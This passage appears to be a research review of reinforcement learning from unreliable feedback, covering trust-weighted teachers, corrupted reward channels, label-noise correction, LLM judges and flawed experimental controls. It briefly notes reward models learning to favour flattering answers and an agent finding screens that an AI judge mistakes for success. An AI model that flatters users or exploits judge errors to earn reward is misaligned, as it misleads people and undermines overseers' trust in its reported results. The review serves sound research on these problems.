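The researchers compared TriTrust-PBRL with three other methods that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE treats all answers equally, RIME filters out answers that look wrong, and MCP blends comparisons to reduce the effect of wrong answers. Three of the four simulated teachers were reliable, and one gave reversed answers. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME about half as often, and the others almost never. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the other methods scored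 at most 570. Its success rate at opening a door also stayed high, while PEBBLE's was much lower. The researchers used the fourth task, a walking robot, only to test different groups of teachers and amounts of feedback.

The margins were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random. RIME and MCP were designed to detect individual bad answers, not a teacher who is always wrong, so the reversed teacher was a hard case for them. Such teachers may also be rare among people. In a simplified test, when a teacher reversed only half of the answers, the program's trust in that teacher settled near zero, so it ignored them.

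### Which camp is right?

TriTrust-PBRL learns trust from the reward and the reward from the teachers, so it can get both backwards. If the program reverses the learned reward and every trust value, the two minus signs cancel:

σ((−α_k)(−ΔR)) = σ(α_k ΔR)

Suppose two people always prefer the seven-move route in the grid world and one always prefers the detour. The program can explain this equally well by assuming that the short route is better and the third person's answers are reversed, or that the detour is better and the first two people's answers are reversed. Both explanations predict the same answers, so they have the same likelihood, and further comparisons of this kind can't decide between them. The calculation from agreement rates has the same ambiguity, since a squared score of 0.64 could mean 0.8 or −0.8.

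TriTrust-PBRL determines the reward's orientation by starting with a learned reward of zero and equal trust in every teacher. The reward first moves in the direction favored by the larger group, reliable or reversed teachers, and the trust values then adjust to fit. Hosseini and colleagues ran synthetic tests with every mixture of ten reliable, random and reversed teachers. The method found the correct orientation in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, and did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal. In a test with one reliable teacher and three reversed ones, it was wrong in all 200 runs. Random teachers barely affect the direction, so two reliable teachers can be enough against one reversed teacher and two random ones.

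The result also depends on the reward's initial values. When these were large and random, the method was right in only 36% of runs with three reliable teachers and one reversed teacher, because the first trust updates favored whichever teachers happened to agree with the random reward.

A majority of non-experts is unlikely to be wrong about everything, but may well share a particular error. Suppose seven out of ten people mistake the lava cell next to the start for floor, and all ten agree about everything else. If most comparisons concern other cells, everyone gets positive trust, but the learned reward still treats the lava as floor. If most comparisons concern the lava cell, the other three people get negative trust, so the program reverses their correct answers and counts them as further support for the mistake.

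Some methods try to allow for shared errors. *Max-MIG* (2019) also learns from the items that people label, and is designed to work even if some labellers make highly correlated mistakes. It assumes that the items and the labels are related only through the true label. That may hold if people copy each other, but probably not if the lava looks like floor to everyone, because the appearance of the cell then predicts the wrong label. *JABER* (2026), which checks labels from AI judges, leaves open whether judges agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. This avoids false confidence, but the program still needs other evidence to choose between the two explanations.

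A task reward can provide that evidence, because an agent that falls into the lava has a reason to doubt the seven teachers, regardless of their number. Without a task reward, a few comparisons with known answers could show whether TriTrust-PBRL has learned the whole reward in reverse, but they would reveal the mistake about the lava only if one of them involved the lava cell.

A minority of teachers may also want something different. Chhan and colleagues simulated fifteen people judging a one-legged robot, eleven of whom wanted it to run forward and four of whom wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights had opposite signs, so a single weighted vote would have reversed the jumpers' answers, even though they were correct about their own goal. With 150 simulated people, the program identified the two groups automatically and produced a verdict for each, with error rates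 of about 0% and 1%.

Later in training, the robot could run and jump at the same time, and the groups no longer disagreed about its behaviour. The program could then no longer tell them apart, but doing so also mattered less. When the groups do disagree, separating them doesn't settle whose goal the robot should pursue. Negative trust makes sense only if everyone is trying to answer the same question. Otherwise, as Hosseini and colleagues warn, reversing a dissenter's answers can override a legitimate preference.

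### Letting advisers state their own uncertainty

A program can let advisers attach a degree of uncertainty to each suggestion instead of inferring their reliability. This could help a correct minority, because three people who are sure about the lava could outweigh seven who are guessing. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) represent a suggestion as an opinion with four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability of an action before any advice, which is 0.25 with four actions.

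Suppose someone gives the lava cell next to the start the worst possible rating but is only half sure. The opinion is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25). An untrained agent in the starting square moves right with probability p = 0.25. The program combines the two as follows:

(p × u + p × b) / (1 − p × d − (1 − p) × b) = 0.125 / 0.875 = 0.143

The other three moves keep their 0.25, so the program rescales all four to add up to 1. "Right" ends up at 0.16 and each of the others at 0.28. "Right" would fall only to 0.22 at u = 0.8, but to zero at u = 0, so a mistake made with full confidence can rule out a good move.

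The researchers tested this on a map of 144 cells, a fifth of them holes. An adviser rated 5% or 10% of the cells before training, and the agent earned 1 point whenever it reached the goal. The table shows the average total over 10,000 episodes, alongside results from a similar experiment in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*.

| Uncertainty | 2024, 10% of cells | 2024, 5% of cells | 2025, 10% of cells | 2025, 5% of cells |
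|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 607 | 607 | 698 | 698 |
| 0 | 8,908 | 7,576 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 4,657 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 1,718 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 1,360 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 629 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Even hesitant advice raised the average, although in the 2025 experiment the gains were statistically significant only up to an uncertainty of 0.4.

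The 2024 study also combined two advisers who each knew part of the map and were less certain about cells farther from their own position. When one was at the start and the other at the goal, and each rated 10% of the cells, the agent earned 7,552. With advisers in the other two corners, it earned 4,925. So it helped to have an adviser who knew the area around the start, where every episode begins.

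These experiments don't show that stating uncertainty helps. The advisers were the researchers themselves, and in the single-adviser tests they could see the whole map. Doubt about good advice only weakens it, so the totals generally fall as uncertainty rises. Any benefit would have to come from wrong advice that the adviser was unsure about, which the experiments did not test.

The advisers also did not state their own uncertainty. The experimenters set it to fixed levels or calculated it from distance, because they expected people to find it hard to put a number on their doubts. Distance may be a reasonable substitute when an adviser is guessing about an area they have never seen, but it doesn't help when an adviser standing next to the lava mistakes it for floor.

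It is therefore still unclear whether non-experts know when they are unsure, and there is some reason to doubt it. The people whose verdicts in Mountain Car were no better than chance had just learned the solution, so they might well have said they were certain. Researchers could test this directly by asking non-experts to rate their confidence in each suggestion and checking whether the wrong ones get lower ratings. If they do, the agent can discount low-rated suggestions before acting on them. If wrong suggestions get equally high ratings, weighting by stated confidence would give the most assertive advisers more influence without improving the agent's decisions.

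## Judging suggestions without a trusted reward

A mistake about the lava eventually shows up in the agent's score, but many language models learn without such a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model trains to earn high predicted scores. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers value the method for conveying intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into a formula.

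When a reward model is trained on annotators' preferences, those preferences define success. If annotators prefer flattering answers, the model gives flattering answers a high reward. REPaIR, which needs a correct task reward, would then rate the annotators as trustworthy because the answers they prefer score well.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only a reported reward, which may differ from the true one.

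The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. Suppose the agent sees a reward of 1 in one cell and 0 in another. The rewards may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0 and 1 and something has reversed them. The agent sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it truly earns 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. An agent that can't rule out any form of corruption therefore can't do well in every world. Its worst-case loss, compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. (Several teachers who may be reversed create a similar ambiguity.)

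Limiting the number of false rewards doesn't always help. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks in which at most two states have false rewards, most states are fairly good and the agent can go anywhere. Even an agent that tries to work out which rewards are false can settle permanently in a bad state, because it learns about each state only by being there and has no other source to check the reward against. With ten suspect states, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

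The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward from more than one place. Suppose there are two cells, and the agent knows that at most one gives false information. If both cells indicate that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, because otherwise both would be giving false information. But if each cell provides information only about itself, the agent can't rule out that both are worth 0 or both are worth 1. More generally, the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a place known to be reliable, or from more than 2q places of which at most q are unreliable.

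Both conditions require knowledge that the rewards don't provide. Everitt and colleagues also had faulty sensors in mind, and they warn that human irrationality probably calls for different assumptions. If seven people mistake a lava cell for floor, at least eight others must see it correctly to outvote them.

### Correcting for known error rates

One workable assumption is that verdicts are wrong at random, at known rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) uses this assumption to correct rewards before the agent learns from them. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the assumption rules out most forms of corruption.

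Let r* be 1 for good behaviour and 0 for bad, and let r be the person's verdict. The false-positive rate ρ0 is the probability of approving bad behaviour, and the false-negative rate ρ1 is the probability of rejecting good behaviour. The average verdict is then ρ0 for bad behaviour and 1 − ρ1 for good behaviour, or in one line

E[r] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) r*

Subtracting ρ0 and dividing by the term in brackets gives a corrected verdict whose average is r*:

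r̂ = (r − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, an approval counts as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a disapproval as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for good behaviour and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for bad behaviour.

This can change which policy is best. Suppose the grid-world agent has no task reward, and after every move a person with these error rates says whether it has reached the goal. Wandering along the top row forever earns false approvals with a discounted total of 2. Walking straight to the goal earns only 1.42, because the approvals stop when the episode ends. After the correction, wandering earns 0 and the direct route earns 0.53. If the person instead gives a single verdict at the end of each episode, without discounting, the correction shifts and rescales every policy's average reward in the same way, so the best policy stays the same.

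The corrected verdicts are right on average but individually noisy. A good move would always receive 1 with exact rewards, but here it receives either 1.14 or −0.29. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of samples needed, which grows with 1/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)². This factor is about 2 in the example. If both rates are 0.4, an approval counts as 3 and a disapproval as −2, and the factor rises to 25. If both rates are 0.5, the formula divides by zero because the verdicts contain no information.

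Someone also has to know how often the rewards are wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate this by collecting many rewards for the same move, treating the combined result as the true reward, and counting how often individual rewards differ from it. On five Atari games with artificial errors, their method improved the average score of a standard algorithm by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and 80.8% at 30%. But if a person approved of the same lava cell every time, the method would count no errors there.

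In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) instead measured the error rates on labelled examples. Their agent operates a computer by clicking and typing. An AI model looks at the final screenshot and judges whether the agent has completed the task. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third of them, with correct labels, to measure the judge's errors on each operating system. The table shows success rates on three public benchmarks.

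| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected verdicts, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, an agent for each system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts, an agent for each system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average with a separate agent for each operating system, but only 1.6 with a shared one. The larger gain is hard to explain. The judge gives one verdict per attempt, so within one operating system the correction does little more than shift and rescale the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan note that in theory such changes don't affect their type of algorithm, although the scale of the reward can affect training in practice. Some of the gain may be luck, since they report a single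 success rate for each setting, with no margin of error.

The method depends on whoever labels the held-out tasks, and careful labelling takes a lot of time. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of verdicts on computer-use agents, three people judged each recording independently and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. The measured rates can also go out of date as the agent improves and reaches new screens. If the agent finds a screen that the judge always mistakes for success, the correction makes the problem worse, because each false approval now counts for more than 1.

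### Different error rates for different answers

People may judge short factual answers well but be too easily impressed by long ones, and a single pair of error rates can't describe this. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate rates for every answer with the help of a few labels known to be correct:

1. A small neural network guesses the false-positive and false-negative rates for each answer.
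2. The program uses these rates to correct the noisy labels with the formula above.
3. It measures how badly the corrected labels match the clean ones, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch.
4. Once the network has learned the rates, the program trains the reward model, correcting the training loss in the same way.

To measure the mismatch, the program pairs noisy examples with clean ones so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. The difference is larger if the labels differ or the answers are unlike each other. Suppose people approve of 60% of long answers, but only 30% of similar answers in the clean set are good. To bring the average label down to 30%, the network's estimate of how often people approve of bad long answers must be at least 43%. If its estimate of how often they reject good ones is zero, an approval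 counts as 1 and a disapproval as −0.75, so the average over all the long answers is 0.3.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets of rated answers. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied by answer. The table shows R², which measures how well the reward model predicts unflipped test labels. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average rating for every answer scores 0.

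| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best existing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating the rates separately made a large difference, especially on HelpSteer. CleanRM's advantage over TrainRef, which also uses the clean labels, was much smaller. Better reward models also led to safer language models. After training with CleanRM's reward model, one model scored 0.794 on a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.749 for TrainRef and 0.665 without correction. CleanRM also needed few clean labels. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of them, about 1% of the training data, even at a 20% noise rate.

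The flipped labels probably suited the method. The researchers set each answer's error rate with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the errors followed patterns that a similar network could detect. Human errors may depend on things missing from any network's input, such as how tired the annotator was. CleanRM also needs clean examples that resemble the answers people misjudge. The examples here were "clean" only in that the researchers hadn't flipped their labels, so CleanRM would reproduce any bias the original annotators shared.

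### Tracing damage to individual labels

A small trusted set can also help to find the individual labels that do the most harm. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate what would happen to the reward model's error on the trusted set if one training label d counted slightly more:

influence(d) = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

The gradient ∇ℓ(d) shows how the loss for this label changes with the reward model's parameters, and ∇L is the corresponding gradient for the trusted set. The matrix H measures how strongly the full training set constrains the parameters. A positive influence means the label increases the error on the trusted set.

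A reward model might have a single parameter, the number of points it awards per extra word. Training on a label that marks the longer of two answers as better raises this number. If the better answers in the trusted set are the shorter ones, a higher number increases the error on that set, so the label has a positive influence. Calculating this influence doesn't require retraining the model without the label, which would be far too slow for thousands of labels.

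Min and colleagues took 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and changed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second test, they changed 4.17% to favour flattering answers. In random pairs of one changed and one unchanged label, the changed label had the higher influence 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% by chance. At the same false-alarm rate, the method found more of the changed labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for flattery.

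The researchers then searched the original data for real mistakes. Human reviewers judged that 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels were wrong, 38 were right and 15 were ties. Of 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. Flipping all 100 suspicious labels automatically would have spoiled 38 while fixing 47, so the method is much better at choosing labels for a person to recheck than at correcting them.

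The designer must also know which bias to look for. To detect a preference for length, the researchers built a trusted set in which the good answers were short, and it worked better than a general one. Fifty examples were enough, but when the trusted set came from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. A trusted set of short answers will also flag people who preferred a longer answer for good reasons, which may explain some of the 38 false alarms.

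In another experiment, the method helped a simulated non-expert, Bob, to imitate a simulated expert, Alice. Both scored answers on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob 8,218. Adjusting Bob's weights according to the influence of his labels raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%, although the accuracy of the resulting reward model rose by only 2.2%. Bob was unusually easy to help because he already judged each quality exactly as Alice did. A real non-expert who can't tell whether an answer is correct won't improve by giving correctness more weight.

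### A language model as reviewer

The simplest way to use a language model as a reviewer is to ask it to score both answers in a comparison. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) tests this approach among others. If the model gives a higher score to the answer that the person rejected, the program removes or flips the label. This needs no clean labels, but it assumes that the model is right whenever it disagrees with the person.

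Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied the idea to feedback on a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The feedback came from three sets of rules instead of people. The balanced set rewarded safe driving, the aggressive one rewarded speed and frequent lane changes, and the reckless one rewarded abrupt manoeuvres. For each step, Mistral 7B, a small language model, received the situation, the action, the task reward, a note of any collision and the rules' score. It then either accepted the score or labelled it biased and proposed another. In one example, the aggressive rules gave 4.0 to a step that ended in a crash, and the model changed this to −1.5.

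The researchers added the scores to the task reward and trained agents on the total. They also tested a robot arm that had to reach a target. Rewards in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the extra reward | Motorway | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced rules | 28.5 | −38.2 |
| Aggressive rules | 5.9 | −80.3 |
| Reckless rules | 1.8 | −30.0 |
| Language model alone | 28.5 | −11.6 |
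| Aggressive rules, reviewed by the language model | 28.5 | −12.2 |

The review removed the damage from the aggressive rules, but the language model did at least as well without them. So the experiment doesn't show that correcting biased feedback is better than discarding it. The table also lacks an agent trained on the task reward alone, which might have done just as well. The reckless rules beat the balanced ones in the robot arm task, which suggests the labels "biased" and "unbiased" did not mean much there.

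More importantly, the reviewer could see the task reward and the collisions, so it was checking the feedback partly against results. That is impossible when people's preferences define success. If someone prefers a blunt answer to a tactful one, for example, there is no separate result, such as a collision, to check the preference against.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were poor at comparing paths through a simple grid, mainly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 got all 100 comparisons right. Better models and short programs can fix counting errors, but matters of judgement are harder to settle. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four language models assess the same answers. The models agreed on the type of response 99.9% of the time, but on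 whether an answer was faithful to its sources they agreed 84.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 74.7%. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first where a check is most needed, and even full agreement could reflect a shared error.

People can also check the language model. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run simulated power grids. A language model scored the agent's decisions, and experts reviewed scores that looked doubtful, for instance when they didn't match what had happened on the grid. In the smaller grid, the agent broke 7.41% of the operating limits without a language model, 4.26% with one and 2.53% when experts corrected the model. In the larger grid, the figures were 9.61%, 9.33% and 8.29%. Power cost more with expert review than with the language model alone,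 by about 10% in the smaller grid and 25% in the larger one. All the agents used one fixed random seed, so the small differences in the larger grid may not be reliable.

### Whose label is correct?

All four methods need a person or model whose judgement counts as correct, and experts seem the obvious choice. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and non-expert labels for 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, and so did the experts, on 2,885 pairs. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a label, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

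The 9.2% figure isn't reliable enough to use as the non-experts' error rate in the correction formula. The two experts gave different labels for 50.1% of all the pairs, so another two experts might also have disagreed with the first two fairly often. The study can't separate this kind of disagreement from the effect of expertise. The figure also depends on the rule for handling split votes. Across all the pairs, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% under different rules.

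Some of these differences cancel out. Expert and crowd labels ranked the six chatbots in the dataset identically. But a reward model is trained on individual labels, so it could still learn the differences.

Language models are not neutral judges. Jha tested three open models, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the models' preference in 23.7% to 44.6% of cases. When one model was asked for its verdict in a different format, it matched its earlier verdict only 47.2% of the time. A judge like this would flag many labels for reasons unrelated to the person who gave them.

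When a language model disagrees with a person, either may have made a mistake, or they may be applying different standards. Swapping the order of the answers exposes some of the model's errors, and asking the person again exposes some of theirs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally found it much better, but only 58.6% if slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models.

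A person who gives a different answer to the same question three days later may never have had a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should separate such cases from those in which people want different things. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even mental health experts disagreed about the safety of AI responses because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their ratings would produce a score that reflects none of those philosophies.

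Asking the same question again can't distinguish a firm preference from a firm mistake, because people will probably stand by both. Showing the person what they could have missed, such as a factual error in an answer they liked, may help. If they change their mind, the label was a mistake. If they still prefer the answer, the disagreement may be about what makes an answer good, and flipping the label would replace the person's standard with the reviewer's.

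## How filtering changes the reported gains

If an agent learns faster with filtered suggestions than with none, the gain may not come from what people suggested. The filter may account for most of it, or almost any suggestion might have helped by giving the agent extra rewards to find on the way to the goal. A control that replaces the human suggestions with random ones helps to distinguish these explanations.

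### Human subgoals against random ones

Okudo and Yamada (2021) ran this control in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. Ten people aged 23 to 60, half of them graduate students in computer science, each marked two subgoals on a map for each of two navigation tasks. In four-rooms, an agent finds its way through rooms connected by doorways, and in pinball it steers a ball past obstacles. Another five people, all amateurs in computer science, wrote instructions for a robot arm that had to pick up a box and move it to a target. Okudo and Yamada asked them to teach the robot as they would teach their own child. All five gave the same subgoals, which were to get the gripper into position and then grasp the box.

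The program uses potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises with each subgoal the agent reaches in the right order:

Φ = η × (number of subgoals reached so far)

In four-rooms, η was 0.01 and γ was 0.99, so reaching a subgoal earned a reward of about 0.01, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. The control agents used the same formula with randomly generated subgoals. The table shows how long each agent took to reach a chosen level of performance, in episodes for the navigation tasks and in epochs (batches of training) for the robot.

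| Standard | No subgoals | Human subgoals | Random subgoals | Naive shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-rooms, goal within 50 steps | 53.9 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 376 |
| Pinball, goal within 1,000 steps | 101 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 92.0 |
| Pick-and-place, 60% success | 110 | 75 | 175 | 189 |

Random subgoals produced 90% of the average saving in four-rooms (16.2 of 18.0 episodes) and 77% in pinball. In pick-and-place, the agent with random subgoals took longer than the agent without subgoals.

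Okudo and Yamada attribute this to how often a random subgoal is good by chance. About 65% of the random states in four-rooms lay on an optimal path, compared with about 20% in pinball and none in pick-and-place. The same would happen in the grid world, where a third of the safe cells between start and goal are on the shortest route. A random subgoal on that route gives the agent something to find long before it first reaches the goal. Pinball fits the explanation less well, because random subgoals still brought most of the saving there with only about 20% of the states on an optimal path. Perhaps a subgoal slightly off the best path also leads the agent in a useful direction.

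Random subgoals are also a weaker control when fewer of them are good. In pick-and-place, 25 numbers describe each situation, and a random set may describe a situation the robot would never encounter. People can suggest better subgoals than these without knowing much about the task. A harder test would draw the random subgoals from situations that an untrained robot has reached.

In four-rooms, the agents with human subgoals, random subgoals and no subgoals did not differ significantly from one another, and all three significantly beat naive shaping. The test probably missed a real benefit, because results with naive shaping varied enormously and a test that pools the variation of all four groups can easily fail to detect a difference of 18 episodes. Compared directly, the human and unaided groups are about ten standard errors apart. The gap of 1.8 episodes between human and random subgoals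 is far less certain, because it is based on ten sets of subgoals of each kind, and repeating the runs does not add more sets.

In pinball, human and random subgoals both significantly beat learning alone but did not differ significantly from each other. In the robot pick-and-place task, human subgoals significantly beat random ones and naive shaping, but did not significantly beat learning alone. A companion paper, *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021), reports the same number of participants, with the same ages and sexes, so it probably uses the same subgoals and should not count as a second user study.

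Naive shaping also used the human subgoals, but gave the agent a potential of η only while it stood on one. This is ordinary potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but in four-rooms the agent needed seven times as many episodes as it did without help. This is probably because leaving a subgoal brings a penalty of 0.01, while bumping into the wall beside it brings a penalty of only 0.0001. Bumping into the wall forever adds up to the same 0.01, but an inexperienced agent responds only to the immediate difference and may stay on the subgoal. At the end of training, the agent with naive shaping still took 552 steps on average, against 19 with the main method and human subgoals. The paper reports that final performance did not differ significantly, which is hard to believe given these figures. The main method avoids the problem because the potential remains after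 the agent leaves the subgoal.

### Separating the person from the filter

Okudo and Yamada used every subgoal, so their experiment shows what human content adds without a filter. Testing a filter requires five groups of agents. One group gets no suggestions, and the other four get human or random suggestions, with or without the filter. Suppose the agents without suggestions score 40, and the others score as follows.

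| Suggestions | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 60 |
| Random | 34 | 56 |

A paper that compares filtered human suggestions only with no suggestions would report a gain of 20 points. But filtered random suggestions gain 16, so the human content accounts for only 4. Filtering raises the score but reduces the advantage of human suggestions over random ones from 12 points to 4.

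Random suggestions can beat having none because a filter that keeps whatever works is a form of search. Given enough random subgoals, some will lie on a good path, and the filter will keep them. If the filter had thrown out every random suggestion, those agents would have scored 40, and the whole 20-point gain would depend on what the humans suggested.

In this example, filtering adds 22 points with the random suggestions and 14 with the human ones, because more of the random suggestions were worth removing. For the same reason, an experimenter who deliberately adds many errors will usually measure a larger benefit from filtering than one who uses people's suggestions unchanged.

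A control that uses random suggestions should match the human ones in number, timing and form. Otherwise, the comparison also measures the effect of those differences. Other baselines can be mistaken for this control. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* lists a total reward of 0.033 for "random", far below the 698 of the agent without advice. The 0.033 seems to come from an agent that acts at random, so it shows how hard the task is but not how well an agent would do with random advice.

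Agents trained without suggestions should also use a good learning method. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) pre-trained reward models before collecting any human feedback. They recorded 50,000 steps of random behaviour, gave each step the lowest possible reward, and trained the models on this data. This significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of task and algorithm, and never made it significantly worse. Agents can therefore learn some of what people teach them early on, such as that random behaviour is bad, without human help.

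### Charging for trial runs and people's time

Learning curves usually start with the final training run, so they leave out the trial runs used to set up the filter and the time the person spent beforehand. Suppose a robot learns a task in 1,000 attempts alone, 600 with filtered human suggestions and 640 with filtered random ones, so random suggestions again bring 90% of the saving. Choosing the filter's settings takes four trial runs of 50 attempts each. The person spends 90 minutes on instructions and suggestions, and each minute of their time is worth two robot attempts.

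| Cost, in robot attempts | No suggestions | Human, filtered | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 1,000 | 600 | 640 |
| Trial runs | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Person's time | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Total for one robot | 1,000 | 980 | 840 |
| Total per robot, if five share the suggestions | 1,000 | 676 | 680 |

The saving from human suggestions shrinks from 40% to 2%. If the session took two hours, the total would be 1,040 and the robot would have done better alone. Random suggestions are now clearly the better choice for a single robot, because they take up nobody's time. The small advantage of human suggestions makes up for the time spent on the session only when at least five robots share them.

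A ninety-minute feedback session is realistic. In a study by Muslimani and Taylor, people compared clips of an agent as it learned one of two simple balancing tasks. Sessions took between an hour and an hour and a half, even though the budget was only 40 or 48 comparisons per algorithm. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of how much time a person spent.

Counting only the time a person spends at the controls also leaves out some of their work. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that a two-armed robot learning to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket was under human control for 18.1% of its training steps with their method, compared with 25.2% with the best alternative. The person spent less time in control, but still had to watch the rest of the training and reset the bottle and backpack between attempts.

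Trial runs can matter far more than anything else. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) gave 32 computer science students with very little experience of reinforcement learning 45 minutes each to write shaping rewards. Sixteen of them worked on Pursuit, a task in which two predators chase a prey on a grid, and fifteen of their sixteen shaping rewards helped. With shaping, the predators needed an average of 45 turns to catch the prey during training, compared with 144 without it.

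The students could test their drafts whenever they liked, and each test trained an agent for up to 100,000 games. A student who tested ten drafts used up to a million games that the learning curve leaves out. These extra games matter little in a simulation that runs 100,000 of them in a few seconds, but they would make the procedure impractical on a physical robot.

The other sixteen students wrote shaping rewards for the video game Mario, and eleven of those rewards failed to improve on the standard agent. In Pursuit, it is enough to reward moves towards the prey, but a Mario who just heads right runs into enemies and falls into gaps. Each test also took up to half a minute, compared with a few seconds in Pursuit, which left students less time to experiment. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the time limit. If they are right, part of the benefit in Pursuit came from quick tests rather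 than from what the students knew.

Filters that save human effort may use more computing time. *AERO* (2026) describes a method for training language models that requests a verdict only when its own reward models disagree, and notes that query counts leave out the extra computation. Over three training runs, the method made 81,800 queries, but it also generated 3.84 million answers and used about 160 hours of GPU time. This trade can be worthwhile when verdicts come from paid experts, but less so when they come from a cheap program.

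### Settings and teachers chosen afterwards

A filter has settings, such as how far to trust a teacher, and researchers often choose them on the task they report. Okudo and Yamada tried five values of η in four-rooms, from 0.01 to 100, using one participant's subgoals. They then used the best value for all participants in the same task, and for the random and naive agents too. The choice mattered a great deal, since η = 1 could make learning worse. A person with a new task would have to repeat the search or guess. (The best values in the two navigation tasks were both a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, which might serve as a first guess.)

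Keeping the best of several settings inflates the result, just as keeping the best of several suggestions does. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. The remedy is again to use fresh runs, preferably on other tasks.

Tuning every method equally makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve this problem. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, tuned every setting of every algorithm separately for each task. Its scores show what each algorithm can do after careful tuning, which is more than most people will get from it on a new task. Griffith and colleagues went further in their main tests of policy shaping and gave the agent the teacher's true reliability.

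Choosing teachers after seeing their results distorts the reported gains even more. Five of the sixteen shaping rewards that students wrote for Mario helped, and a paper that reported only those five would make non-experts look like excellent teachers. The same happens, less visibly, when researchers exclude people who "did not understand the task" after seeing how their agents performed. A filter may drop a teacher during training, as long as the agent's score includes the episodes used to identify that teacher as bad.

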